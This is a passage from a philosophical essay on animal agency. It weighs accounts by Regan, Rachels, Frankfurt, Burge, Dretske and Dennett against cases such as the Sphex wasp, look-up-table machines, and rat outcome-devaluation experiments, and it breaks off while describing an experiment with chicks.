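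The dog could meet the first requirement whenever nobody confines it. It probably fails the second, since Frey wanted people to rank their desires and control the lesser ones for the sake of the greater. It fails the third because it has no conception of its life as a whole. Frey connected these requirements to the value of a life by claiming that its value depends on its quality, its quality on its richness, and its richness on its scope for enrichment.

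Comstock objected that many normal adults aren't autonomous in this sense, and described one he called Carrie. She is forty-seven, has raised six children, and has been a school secretary for twenty-five years. She leaves her typewriter to comfort lost five-year-olds and quietly settles quarrels among the staff. She would rather be volunteering at the hospital, or perhaps nursing, but she never chose a plan of life and is not sure she approves of people who do. Comstock thought her life was of very high moral quality. He agreed with Frey that animals lack autonomy, but thought this implied very little about how we may treat them.

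Frey was not convinced that Carrie lacked autonomy in the way that animals do, and he had a point. Comstock says that Carrie cannot take control of her life, yet she has compared her own upbringing with her children's and formed a view about it. She seems to have most of the ability Frey required, but to have made little use of it. The example does show how different planning a life is from acting. When Carrie gets up from her desk to put an arm round a crying child, she is acting as plainly as anyone does, and she would be even if she had drifted into every job she ever had.

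Robert Elliot's *Moral Autonomy, Self-Determination and Animal Rights* (1987), published in *The Monist* like Frey's paper, begins with Singer's utilitarianism, which holds that we should maximise pleasure and the satisfaction of preferences in creatures of any species. Elliot noted that, on this theory, how we treat an individual matters only instrumentally. It would be no loss in itself if a keeper satisfied all a wolf's preferences and left it nothing to decide.

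It helps to distinguish the two ideas in Elliot's title, moral autonomy and self-determination. A young wolf that leaves its pack and settles in another valley has determined a good deal about how its life will go. It did not ask whether it was entitled to leave, so it showed no moral autonomy, and it had no plan of the kind Frey wanted. Self-determination in this sense depends on how an animal's choices add up over time, so it takes more than a single action, but it does not obviously require reflection.

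### Toddlers, drivers and definitions

The two-year-old who pushed a chair towards the biscuit tin fails all of these tests. Frankfurt could accept this, since he already counted her as a wanton and wantons are agents. Korsgaard instead holds that a young child is a rational being at an early stage of life. In *Reply to MacLean, Schapiro, and Wallace*, she says that a demented person is a defective being of the rational kind, not a being of another kind.

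This may help to explain why the child and the demented person have the moral status of other human beings, but it does not help anyone who thinks that action itself requires reflection. Whether the girl is acting when she pushes the chair depends on what is going on in her now, not on what she will be able to do at twenty. It would be very hard to believe that she only starts to act some years later. Korsgaard avoids this result because she grants that even a cat acts.

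Adults also do most things without reflecting. Comstock, in his later essay on La Mettrie's objection, points to growing evidence that healthy adults control themselves non-consciously most of the time. A woman driving home may change gear, slow down for a bend and brake for a cat while thinking about her promotion. Defenders of the demanding views can reply, as the Kantian did about the adult who loses her temper, that their views require only the ability to reflect. Frankfurt said that people may act on the desires they want to act on without any forethought, as a naturally kind person does.

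However, if the driver's ability to reflect played no part in her braking, then something else made it an action, and the dog may have that too. Her ability was probably still available, in that she would have begun to think if the brake pedal had felt wrong, but this seems more like a safeguard on her action than what made it an action.

The two sides may be defining different things. In *Agency and Moral Status* (2017), Jeff Sebo argues that we need more than one conception of agency, because the traditional one counts most humans as agents and few if any animals. With two conceptions, Regan's account can describe the dog's kind of agency and Frankfurt's the woman's. In *Animal Agency* (2009), Steward resists treating the question as a mere choice between stipulated definitions. She cites evidence from developmental psychology that children acquire a basic concept of agency very early,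 before they have fully developed concepts of belief and desire.

If that is the concept we still use, reflection was never part of it, and anyone who makes reflection necessary for agency is discussing a different concept. The evidence is a weaker guide to what falls under the concept, since a small child might well apply it to a clockwork mouse. Even if Sebo is right that there are two conceptions, there is still a dispute about what the dog lacks when it has the first kind of agency without the second.

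### Changing what an animal wants

Suppose a vet operates on a dog so that it wants a walk only once a week. The dog still has preference autonomy, so Regan's definition doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. Regan could call the missing walks a deprivation, but Marc Wilcox (2022), in *The Harm of Desire Modification in Non-Human Animals*, asked whether the change itself could harm an animal. He imagined someone painlessly changing a wild animal's desires while it slept, so that it would be just as satisfied afterwards. He thought that even this animal would be worse off, though it would never know.

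Philosophers usually say that brainwashing harms a person by undermining her autonomy. It may leave her with desires that do not fit her deepest values, or bypass her ability to examine a desire before she adopts it. Wilcox accepted the common view that animals cannot reflect on or revise their desires, so he could not use either explanation for animals. He also rejected an older explanation, given by Bernard Rollin and others, that brainwashing harms an animal by making it behave unnaturally for its species. Individual animals can have unusual desires of their own, like the wild polar bear that regularly played with a sled dog. That explanation also concerns which desires an animal has, while Wilcox was concerned with how it acquired them.

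Wilcox's own account starts from the way animals ordinarily form desires. An animal has a sensation, comes to believe that something is pleasant or unpleasant, and then wants it or wants to avoid it. Its choices affect which sensations it has, and so which desires it forms. If it bites into a sour fruit, it can spit it out and look elsewhere. Wilcox concluded that an animal has some control over how its desires form, and some ownership of those desires, without ever thinking about them. Surgery or drugs can remove this control by inserting a desire directly. Conditioning can remove it by forcing sensations on an animal that cannot get away, as when an experimenter shocks a mother monkey whenever she approaches her infant until she no longer wants to touch it. Offering a dog a biscuit for walking calmly on the lead is different, because the dog is free to refuse it.

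In effect, this is a procedural theory like the one Christman gave for people, but without the requirement of reflection. It is an attractive compromise, and it explains why the operation on the dog seems worse than patient training that produces much the same desire. Wilcox offered it as a first sketch. He admitted that the boundary between harmful and harmless methods is vague, and that he could not yet explain what is bad about addiction in an animal. If a chimpanzee took up cigarettes of its own accord, its craving would have arisen in the ordinary way, so the theory would apparently count the craving as its own.

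Desires that no choice produced raise a deeper problem. When a young dog reaches puberty, hormones make it want a mate, and it need not have learned from any earlier sensation that mating is pleasant. Wilcox's account implies that this desire is less the dog's own than its taste for a particular biscuit, which seems backwards. He could reply that only interference by another agent reduces ownership. But then a brain tumour with the same effect as the vet's operation would not reduce the dog's ownership of its desires, even though the dog would have had no more part in that change than in the operation.

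"Control" is also too strong a word for how animals acquire preferences. An animal that spits out a sour fruit controls what is in its mouth, but its later dislike of that fruit is only a side effect. People acquire most of their tastes in the same way, and those tastes are still their own. But a woman who is fond of olives can ask whether she would be better off without that fondness.

The main question is whether a desire can be an agent's own if the agent cannot question it. The regress shows that a person can own a desire she has never questioned, since otherwise nobody would own any. But she may still need to be able to question it, and the demanding views can rest on that weaker claim. Whether the claim is true depends on what this ability contributes to the desires she never questions. Perhaps it only makes her answerable for them. In that case it matters for praise and blame, but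 the dog's wish to be in the lane is as much its own as her fondness for olives is hers. Frankfurt would say the ability contributes more, because owning a desire means siding with it, and a creature can side with its desires only if it can also side against some of them.

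## Where responding ends and acting begins

Philosophers who stress reflection mostly agree that the dog acts. Because they are interested in persons, they seldom ask how much simpler than a dog something can be and still act. Anyone who uses Regan's or Rachels's standard as an account of agency has to ask this, because wasps, single cells, plants and machines all respond to what happens around them. Some of these may be merely responding systems, meaning that their output depends on their input but no goal of their own explains it. It is hard to say what it is to have a goal of one's own, and harder to find out whether something has one.

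### A thermostat, a seedling and a single cell

The thermostat fails Regan's standard because a warm room does not please it. It fails Rachels's because its engineer would have devised any new strategy it had. Both verdicts seem right, but they depend on the words "preference" and "devise", which are much harder to apply to things that are less like us than dogs are.

A bean seedling on a windowsill bends towards the window because light from one side makes a growth hormone collect on the shaded side of the stem, where the cells then lengthen more. If someone turns the pot round, the stem slowly curves back. In a dark cupboard, the seedling grows tall, thin and pale, which outdoors might carry it up through dead leaves into the light. Regan would say that the seedling has no preferences, since he excluded even amoebae. But it seems to meet Rachels's standard, because when bending is useless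 in the dark, it does something else that may work.

*Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped, single-celled pond creature, has more responses than the seedling. When an experimenter keeps squirting an irritant at it, it may bend away, reverse the beating of its hairs, contract, and finally let go of its anchorage and swim off. The order is not random. We could discount the garden machine's success because its builder had thought of its stored fallback moves. *Stentor*'s strategies came from natural selection, which has no aims and devises nothing, so we can't say that they belong to somebody else, although it would be odd to say that the cell worked them out.

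### The wasp and the cricket

A female *Sphex* digger wasp paralyses crickets and stores them in her burrow as food for her young. She leaves the cricket at the entrance, goes in alone as if to check the burrow, comes out, and drags the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is underground, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. In the version most philosophers know, she did this forty times in a row and never pulled the cricket straight in. Peter Carruthers told it as a true story in *Animals and Rational Agency*, a chapter of a 1992 book, to show that behaviour must be flexible as well as useful before we call it intelligent. Daniel Dennett wrote about the wasp repeatedly over thirty years, and Douglas Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for mindless behaviour that looks clever.

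The story is much less reliable than its popularity suggests. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, found that philosophers had taken it from Dean Wooldridge, an engineer who included it in a 1963 book about the brain. Wooldridge's probable source, a popular 1931 biology book, also described in the same paragraph an American wasp that dragged her prey straight in after a few trials, but Wooldridge left that wasp out. The forty repetitions came from the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who reported them in 1879. But Fabre had also tried the trick on another colony of the same species. There, it worked on the first wasp two or three times before she seized the cricket by its antennae and took it inside, and her neighbours soon did the same. The next day, at yet another site, the trick worked every time.

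Keijzer also collected later trials by George and Elizabeth Peckham, Gerard Baerends, Walter Teschner and Jane Brockmann, who used several kinds of digger wasp.

| Observer | Wasp | Longest run of repeated visits |
|---|---|---|
| The Peckhams, about 1900 | *Sphex ichneumonea*, one wasp | 7 |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | 20 |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | 3 or 4 |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Podalinia affinis*, one wasp | 15 |
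| Brockmann, 1985 | *Sphex ichneumoneus*, 31 wasps | 15, the most her test allowed |

Brockmann's study was the most systematic. She moved each wasp's prey to fifteen places in random order, between two and eight centimetres from the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke the routine and took the prey straight in, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. Of the 22 wasps that completed the test or broke the routine, a little under half broke it. When she retested fourteen wasps, four kept repeating the visit and five broke the routine.

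The wasp's repeated visit to the burrow is not necessarily stupid either, just as a traveller is not an automaton because she checks for her passport each time somebody moves her bag. Teschner noticed that some wasps use the visit to turn round, going in head first and coming out facing the prey. Brockmann thought that it protected the wasp against prey getting stuck in the burrow.

One of Teschner's wasps came close to meeting Rachels's standard. She had dug her burrow on a steep slope, and six times her caterpillar slid away before she could turn round and grab it. The seventh time, she took hold of it by the middle instead of the front, hauled it up above the hole, braked it with her legs while she turned, and pulled it in. This fits all four of Rachels's steps if the wasp wanted the caterpillar in the burrow, but Rachels asked for a sufficient number of successes, and this was only one.

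Even if the popular version were true, it would not show that the wasp merely responds. The man with dementia keeps opening the wrong cupboard, but he acts each time. Rigidity counts against adaptive rationality but only weakly against agency. Keijzer suggests that the story persuades people because it shows an experimenter taking complete control of the wasp. He cites a 2003 experiment in which things that usually looked alive stopped looking alive once viewers could start the display at will. But control by somebody else doesn't rule out agency. A swindler may control his victim thoroughly, and the victim still acts when he signs the cheque.

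### A stored answer for every situation

Suppose an engineer with unlimited time lists every situation the dog could meet in the garden in one morning, along with what a sensible dog would do in each. She then builds a mechanical dog that finds its situation in this look-up table and carries out the listed action. Each entry has to cover what has already happened as well as the present scene, because a sensible dog that has just found wire across the gap will not go straight back to it. Ned Block described a machine of this kind in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981). It stored every sensible conversation of a certain length, and he thought it no more intelligent than a toaster.

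The mechanical dog has no preferences, so it fails Regan's standard. But no one could tell it from a real dog by setting obstacles that morning. It would meet Rachels's standard if that standard did not include the words "wants" and "devises".

This gives a general argument against defining agency by performance. Any test that somebody actually carries out has a finite number of situations, so a machine could pass it by looking up a stored response to each one. The table entry fully explains what the machine does, and the machine has no goal that explains why the entry is there. Something without goals could therefore pass any performance test, however long. This means that agency can't consist in passing such a test, though passing may be excellent evidence of agency.

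The engineer had a goal when she filled in the table, but that goal was hers, not the machine's. The entries could in principle have come from a random process that happened to get every one of them right. The mechanical dog would then behave in the same way, though nobody would have had a goal.

Real cases of matched performance are fairly common. *Animals and Rational Agency* describes Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to count objects by stamping his hoof. He was watching his audience, who gave tiny signs, such as an intake of breath, when he reached the right number. If nobody present knew the answer, he kept stamping. Hans was certainly an agent, but his correct answers had misled people about what he was doing. Performance is still valuable as evidence because another test exposed the mistake. With the mechanical dog, no test within the range of the table would help.

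The best reply is that nobody could build the mechanical dog. Suppose that a hundred yes-or-no facts describe the garden at any moment, such as whether the gate is latched or whether it is raining, and that the dog makes ten decisions in a morning. There are then 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible histories, or about 10³⁰¹, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The engineer could save space by ignoring facts that make no difference to a dog that wants to reach the lane. But she would need a rule for telling which facts matter, and the more facts the rule excluded, the less the machine would resemble a lookup table.

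Anything the size of a dog that copes with so many situations must therefore produce its responses from something far more compact than a stored answer for each one, such as a memory of the garden and a place to get to. Novelty strengthens the case, since nobody can store an answer to an obstacle that nobody foresaw. Hurley similarly argues in *Making Sense of Animals* that what an intentional agent perceives does not lead to one invariable response, and that the agent can try, fail and try other means to the same end. When a single end makes sense of many different means, including new ones, explaining each separately becomes perverse.

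I would be surprised if many readers needed more than this to set the table aside when looking at a real dog.

Ruling out the table does not show that the dog wants anything, because a car's route planner does not use a table either. Carruthers requires more than successful sorting to credit an animal with concepts, since a machine can sort potatoes by weight without any concept of weight. He looks for beliefs and desires that combine as in practical reasoning: doing X will get me Y, I want Y, so I shall do X. The planner's calculation has much the same form, with a stored destination in place of the desire. Breadth and novelty are strong evidence of a goal in the thin sense of a target that controls a search, but weaker evidence that reaching the target matters to whatever is searching.

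### Which movements belong to the creature

If performance can't define agency, something about how a movement comes about may. In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Frankfurt described the task as explaining the contrast between what an agent does and "what merely happens to him" (quoted in *Mind and Reality*). Many philosophers had answered that an action is a movement with the right mental causes. Frankfurt replied with the example of a spider. A spider walking across a table directly controls the movements of its legs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. If a boy ties threads to the legs and pulls them, they may move in just the same way, but the spider is no longer moving them. Frankfurt thought the same contrast exists in people, so it couldn't depend on abilities that spiders lack.

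Harry Frankfurt proposed that an agent guides its actions. Guidance involves adjusting a movement to make up for interference, or at least being ready to. A driver coasting downhill may leave the pedals alone because she is happy with her speed, but she is still guiding the car. Adjustment alone is not enough, because her pupils also adjust to the light and she does not guide them. The creature itself must make the adjustments, not merely some mechanism inside it.

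*Action, Deviance, and Guidance* presents this idea as an alternative to causal theories, which have trouble with cases like the dog whose eager trembling shakes the latch loose. Frankfurt can say that the dog was not guiding its trembling towards the latch, and that the trembling would not have adjusted to a stiffer latch.

The weak point in Frankfurt's account is the distinction between the creature and its mechanisms. Nerves and muscles move the spider's legs just as they move the pupil, and Frankfurt did not explain what makes the leg movement the spider's own. *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* raises a similar problem for causal theories, asking how movements caused by mental states can count as something the whole agent does. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) criticises recent versions of Frankfurt's view and recommends his other claim, that actions and mere movements are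 inherently different. That claim may be true, but it does not help us decide whether the seedling acts.

Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, and in a book the following year, tried to identify which movements can be attributed to a whole organism without attributing a mind to it. According to Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, Burge started from examples that seem active in any creature, such as swimming, eating and mating. A paramecium eats when it turns its body so that its mouth faces the food. Only a part of it acts when its gullet widens, and the passage of proteins through its membrane is not behaviour. In his view, plants do not behave either, though many biologists use the word more broadly. He described primitive action as coordinated behaviour of the whole organism that issues from its "central behavioral capacities". Sneezing and shivering involve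 the whole animal but do not come from those capacities, so they are not actions.

Pollon objects that nothing in biology corresponds to this centre. Burge suggested that in larger animals it is roughly the central nervous system, but the brain also controls sneezing and shivering. In a single cell, the obvious candidate is the nucleus, but it helps regulate almost everything the cell does, and sensors in the membrane control swimming more directly. We could limit the centre to the parts of the brain that handle perception and intention, but then primitive agency would require the mental states that Burge wanted to do without.

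Burge could reply that he was offering a rough guide, not a definition, and that a centre of control need not be a single organ. This is reasonable for animals with brains, where neuroscientists might eventually find a way to draw his line. For the paramecium, it leaves us with a list of examples and no principle for extending it. Pollon suggests that the most basic agents move about to find the best overall place to be, given several competing needs. He finds this in water fleas and in a single-celled alga that swims. His criterion works well for separating the alga that swims to the light from the seedling that only bends, but it is less convincing as a general line, because a woman writing a letter at a desk is acting without going anywhere.

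In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026), the philosopher James DiFrisco objects that agency is a psychological concept, and that applying it to all life risks crediting every organism with a hidden self-awareness. The philosopher Fermín Fulda thinks that single-celled organisms are too adaptive to be mere machines but lack the open-ended responsiveness to reasons that thinking agents have. His position shows that one can call a bacterium an agent without attributing a mind to it. DiFrisco's warning is still useful, because it is easy to call a cell an agent for Burge's reasons and then assume that it has preferences of Regan's kind.

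### Systems that make themselves

Frankfurt and Burge both rely on the idea of a whole creature. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde ask what makes something a whole. A thermostat is one object because somebody assembled it and finds it convenient to treat it as one, whereas a bacterium keeps producing and repairing its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from the water. If every boundary depended on an observer, they argue, the observer's own boundary would need another observer, and so on without end. Their first condition for agency is therefore individuality, which requires the system to mark itself off from its surroundings.

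They also require interactional asymmetry, which means that the agent must be an active source of what happens between it and its environment. Energy alone can't settle this, since a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Nor can the course of events. A woman who dives off a cliff and a woman who falls off it move through the air in almost the same way. Their solution, in slightly simplified notation, is to write S for the state of the agent, E for the state of the environment, and Q for the conditions on how they affect each other:

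dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), where p is part of Q

The first two equations are symmetrical, because the agent and the environment each change in a way that depends on both. The third holds only for limited periods, during which the agent's own state changes some of the conditions. The diver's muscles take her from standing on rock to falling freely, and gravity then pulls her down. The woman who slips goes through the same change of conditions but doesn't produce it in this way.

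The remaining condition, normativity, requires the system to regulate the interaction by a norm of its own, so that it can succeed or fail. Barandiaran and colleagues test the three conditions on several cases. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual, and her own muscles produce her tremors, but the tremors serve no norm of hers. A kitten whose mother warms it gets what it needs, but the mother does the regulating. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions. Its norm comes from its precarious state, since it will fall apart unless it keeps taking in energy and materials.

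In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) group this proposal with accounts that equate agency with robust goal-directedness, which they consider too permissive. They point out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all display stable or recurrent behaviour. This criticism is unfair to Barandiaran and colleagues, who exclude the thermostat because its norm comes from its user. The flame is a harder case because it helps sustain the process that produces it, though it has no obvious way to regulate its surroundings when its fuel runs low. López-Díaz and Gershenson would also require an agent to anticipate possible futures.

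The greater weakness is that staying alive explains too little of what animals do. The dog may want to go into a lane where cars could kill it. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for norms that sustain a psychological or cultural form of life instead of the body, but this is vague. We would need to know which habits and wishes sustain such a form of life before we could tell whether going into the lane served a norm.

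It matters a great deal whether the norm is the system's own. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, borrow from this account but drop the condition of individuality and accept goals that users set. They conclude that AI systems based on large models satisfy all their conditions more fully than earlier kinds of AI. Their definition suits comparing products, but the route planner also pursues a goal that its user set, so we can't use such a definition to determine whether a system has goals of its own.

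### What a state means, and what predicts best

Dretske looked for the difference between responding and acting in the history of a system's inner states. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he asked why a state that carries information causes one movement rather than another. The shape of the metal strip in a thermostat indicates the temperature, and the strip also switches on the heater, but only because an engineer connected it that way. The fact that the strip indicates temperature explains what it does only by explaining the engineer's decision.

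Suppose a bird eats a brightly marked butterfly, gets sick, and avoids such butterflies afterwards. A brain state that responds to the markings now makes the bird turn away. It has this effect because, in the bird's own experience, the markings went with a nasty meal. For Dretske, what the state represents therefore helps to explain the movement, as the content of a belief should. The state can also be mistaken, because the bird will avoid a harmless butterfly with similar markings too.

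Dretske did not extend this explanation to pure instinct. Natural selection explains why there are wasps with a certain inborn response, but nothing in the individual wasp's experience gave her inner state its effect. His line therefore divides a single wasp's activities. Her visit to the burrow before she brings in the cricket is presumably instinctive. But digger wasps find their way home by landmarks that each wasp has to learn, so her flight back may be an action even if the visit is not.

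Dretske's condition is a sensible way to distinguish an individual's own reasons from its designer's, but it is too strict about instinct. A newborn lamb that struggles to its feet and heads for its mother seems to be acting, even though it has learned nothing about mothers. The condition is also rather lenient about machines, since a robot that learns by trial and error might meet it whether or not anything matters to the robot.

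Dennett doubted that there was any deeper fact of this kind to find. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argued that we can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from its design, or by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. On his view, a thing is an agent if the third method reliably predicts its behaviour best, and we don't need to examine its insides to confirm this. A lectern does not qualify, because we learn nothing new by assuming that it wants to stay put. A thermostat barely qualifies, and Dennett thought that it differed from a person only in degree.

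His reason was that this method picks out a real pattern. Someone who could calculate the movement of every molecule in the dog would still miss something if she didn't notice that it gets to the lane whether it has to use the gap, the plank or the flap. The wasp shows how the method can be a matter of degree. If the wasp always repeated her visit, we would predict her behavior better by knowing the routine than by supposing that she wants the cricket underground. For the wasps that broke out of Brockmann's test, supposing that they wanted this eventually gave the better prediction.

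The best way to predict something's behaviour depends on what the predictor knows. An engineer with the look-up table in front of her can predict the mechanical dog perfectly without mentioning desires. Her neighbour, without the table, will predict it best by treating it as a dog that wants to go out. Dennett could say that the pattern is there whether or not the engineer uses it. But then the mechanical dog is an agent, and anyone who can't believe that will conclude that good predictions are only evidence of agency.

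### Adding a clause to Regan or Rachels

All five proposals admit the dog, at least in most of what it does. They disagree about the hard cases.

| Proposal | Thermostat | Seedling | Wasp | Look-up table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance by the creature | no | unclear | yes | unclear |
| Coordinated behaviour of the whole organism | no | no | yes | no |
| Individuality, asymmetry and its own norms | no | probably | yes | no |
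| What a state represents explains the movement | no | no | when she has learned | no |
| Best predicted as an agent | barely | barely | partly | yes |

Regan left the phrase "with a view to" unexplained, and the idea of guidance would fill that gap. On this account, an individual has preference autonomy if it has preferences and can guide its movements to satisfy them. The dog would be exercising this ability when it pushed at the latch, and pushed harder when the latch stuck, but not when it trembled at the gate. A spider that had preferences would also qualify, though the account would not help us find out whether any spider has them.

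Dretske's condition could tighten Regan's belief requirement. A thermostat with a candle under it would not count as believing that the room is warm, because nothing in the thermostat's own history gave the strip its effect. But the newborn lamb would also have no belief about how to reach its mother, so Regan's standard would exclude it until it had learned something.

Burge's proposal and that of Barandiaran and colleagues would replace Regan's standard rather than complete it, because neither requires preferences. Food is in a bacterium's interest, which is enough for a norm in Barandiaran and colleagues' sense, but this does not show that the bacterium likes or wants food. If needs replaced preferences, Regan's standard would admit bacteria and probably seedlings, which he meant to exclude.

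Rachels's standard needs clearer accounts of "wants" and "devises". If wanting meant pursuing something under a norm of one's own, the route planner would fail because its driver chose Leeds. *Stentor* would come close to passing, since its moves serve its own survival. We could then use Dretske's condition to help exclude it, by saying that an individual devises a strategy only if what it has learned helps explain why it uses that strategy. A dog that has learned that boxes bear its weight can devise a way over a wall it has never climbed. *Stentor*'s inborn sequence would not count, and neither would a list that a builder stored in a machine. A machine that had learned its own routes would meet this condition, but to meet Rachels's standard it would also have to want to arrive.

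On Dennett's proposal, a thing wants X and looks for ways to get it if we predict its behaviour best by supposing that it does. This is the simplest repair, and it would settle the meaning of both words at once. But it also applies to the route planner and the look-up table, and it turns what Rachels uses as evidence into a definition.

Guidance is therefore the best addition to Regan's standard, and Dretske's condition, despite its trouble with instinct, is the best addition to Rachels's. We can't tell from either whether an animal wants anything. To find out, we have to look at more than whether it succeeds. For instance, we can make the thing it seems to want less attractive and see whether it still makes the effort.

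## Experiments that separate goals from habits

In "The Intentionality of Animal Action" (1990), the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a two-part test of whether an animal acts on a desire and a belief. If a rat presses a lever because it wants the food, it should press less when it stops wanting that food. And if it presses because it believes that pressing produces the food, it should press less when pressing no longer affects whether food arrives. Psychologists call behaviour that meets both conditions goal-directed.

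A rat that presses a lever and eats the pellet looks as purposeful as the dog at the hedge, but the sight of the lever may simply trigger the press. Edward Thorndike proposed around 1900 that reward only strengthens the connection between a situation and a response. On his account, past pellets have built the connection between lever and press, and the rat need not expect the press to produce anything. Psychologists call such a response a habit. Blaisdell (2017), in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*, describes two main behavioural ways to tell habits from goal-directed behaviour, which are to change the value of the food and to change what the lever does.

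### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and gave them a different food from time to time regardless of what they did. The experimenters then removed the lever and paired one of the two foods with illness, so that the rats came to dislike it. When they returned the lever, pressing it no longer delivered anything. The rats pressed significantly less if the food paired with illness was the one they had worked for than if it was the other one.

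This procedure is called outcome devaluation, and each part of it rules out a simpler explanation. If the rats had fallen ill while pressing, they might have come to dislike the lever. If illness had put them off everything, spoiling either food would have had the same effect. The final test without food matters most. If the lever had still delivered the spoiled pellets, each press would have been punished, and a habit would have faded too. With no pellets, the rats had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad.

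The rats did not stop pressing completely. Dickinson later suggested that the remaining presses were habits, so a single rat may have pressed both out of habit and in pursuit of a goal within a few minutes.

The rats might have avoided the lever because it reminded them of the spoiled food. Dickinson and colleagues (1996) tested this explanation with a single device that rats could push in either of two directions, each for a different food. Spoiling one food mainly reduced pushes in the direction that had earned it. A dislike of the device could not explain this difference, because the rats pushed the same device for both foods.

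Changes in appetite had a more surprising effect. *Animal emotion* describes experiments in which Bernard Balleine (1992) trained well-fed rats to press for protein pellets or a carbohydrate solution that was new to them. He then tested some of them hungry and others well fed, again without giving them any food. Hunger changed how much the rats pressed only if they had earlier tasted the food while hungry.

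A hungry rat needs food whether or not it has tasted these pellets while hungry. If need alone drove the pressing, the earlier taste should not have mattered. The rats behaved as if they had to learn what the food was worth to them, which is much closer to a preference in Regan's sense than to the needs of a bacterium. Regan would also have required that the pellets felt good to the rats, and the experiment doesn't show this.

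It also shows how easily an experimenter can wrongly conclude that an animal has failed. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, gave the similar example of rats that switch from hungry to thirsty. An experimenter might expect thirst to change how hard the rats work for sugar solution, see no change, and decide that the rats were not acting on a desire. But the rats do adjust if they have previously drunk the solution while thirsty. Heyes and Dickinson therefore advised caution about negative results, but not unlimited caution. People are tempted to explain even a sunflower's turning towards the light by what it wants, and such an explanation is uninformative unless some result would count against it.

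### Changing what the lever does

To test the belief, the experimenter leaves the food alone and changes whether pressing produces it. The strength of the connection is the difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

Suppose that the rat has a 5 per cent chance of getting a pellet in any second when it presses, and no chance in any other second. ΔP is then 0.05. If the experimenter adds free pellets, so that a second without a press also has a 5 per cent chance of bringing one, food follows each press as often as before. But ΔP is now zero, and the rat would get just as much food without pressing.

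This procedure is called contingency degradation. The simplest form of Thorndike's theory predicts that the rat will keep pressing, because its presses are rewarded as often as before. A rat that knows what its pressing achieves should slow down. Hammond (1980) used a very similar procedure with thirsty rats and water, and the rats pressed far less once the free water made pressing pointless.

They might have slowed down because they were less thirsty, or because drinking took up their time. Dickinson and Mulatero (1989) addressed this by giving rats two actions that earned two different foods and then supplying one of the foods free. The rats cut back more on the action that earned that food. A full stomach or lack of time should have affected both actions equally. *The three principles of action* describes a harsher variation, in which pressing prevents food from arriving. A rat that presses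 out of habit will keep pressing for a while and miss the food.

### Why practice can make a rat fail

Adams (1982) ran the devaluation test on rats that had earned either 100 or 500 rewards by pressing a lever. Those that had earned 100 pressed less when their food had been spoiled. Those that had earned 500 pressed as much as rats whose food was still good, although they too had learned to avoid the spoiled food and would probably have refused to eat a pellet if given one.

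Repetition only partly explains how habits form. Colwill and Rescorla found in the 1980s that rats with two actions for two foods stayed sensitive to the value of each food even after extensive training. Dickinson had a better explanation. A rat that is new to the lever sometimes presses a lot and sometimes wanders off, so it can notice that food follows pressing and not wandering. After hundreds of rewards it presses at a steady rate and hardly ever finds out what happens when it doesn't press. A rat with two actions keeps finding out, because whenever it chooses one, it sees that the other's food doesn't appear. Dickinson supported this explanation by reporting that even brief training produces habits if pressing faster brings little extra food, as when each pellet becomes available only after a certain time.

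Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) suggested that the brain estimates the value of pressing in two ways. It can keep a running average of what pressing has brought:

new value = old value + a × (latest reward − old value)

Here *a* is a small fraction that sets how quickly the average changes. Or it can work out the value afresh from what it knows:

value of pressing = P(food | press) × current value of the food

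If illness turns a food's value from 10 to −5, the second estimate changes sign at once. The running average stays near 10, because it changes only after a lever press and the rat got ill away from the lever. Daw and colleagues proposed that whichever estimate is more certain controls behaviour. Long practice at a simple task makes the running average very reliable, so it already controls behaviour when the experimenter devalues the food and makes the average wrong.

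On a third theory, a practised rat chooses a whole routine, such as pressing the lever and then going to the food tray, without reconsidering each step. This theory can explain why pressing can become sensitive to the food's value again after the lever has delivered nothing for a long time, since the failure may break up the routine. The three theories are compatible, and each may be right about some habits.

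The overtrained rat is still an agent on any of them. Agency is a capacity, and the rat could presumably show it at once with a new lever and a new food. The devaluation test classifies the rat's current behaviour, not the rat itself. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) found that people who had practised for longer also kept pressing buttons for a snack they no longer wanted, but de Wit and colleagues (2018) tried five times to produce habits in people through extra training and failed each time.

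A habitual press seems not to be an action by Regan's definition, because the rat doesn't press to satisfy any present desire. It could easily be one by Frankfurt's idea of guidance, since the rat would probably push harder if the lever were stiff. Similarly, a woman who drives halfway to her old office on a Saturday out of habit steers competently round the parked cars but has no wish to arrive. It would be strange to say that the steering merely happened to her, so Regan's definition works better as an account of what an agent must be able to do than as a condition that everything it does must meet.

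### The chicks in the looking-glass

The rats had to give up an old strategy but did not need a new one. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested Rachels's standard much more closely, although he designed the experiment to answer a different question. He put 40 hungry chicks, a few days old, one at a time into a narrow alley with a familiar food cup. Photocells followed each chick's shadow, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For half the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did, and for the rest it moved half as far.

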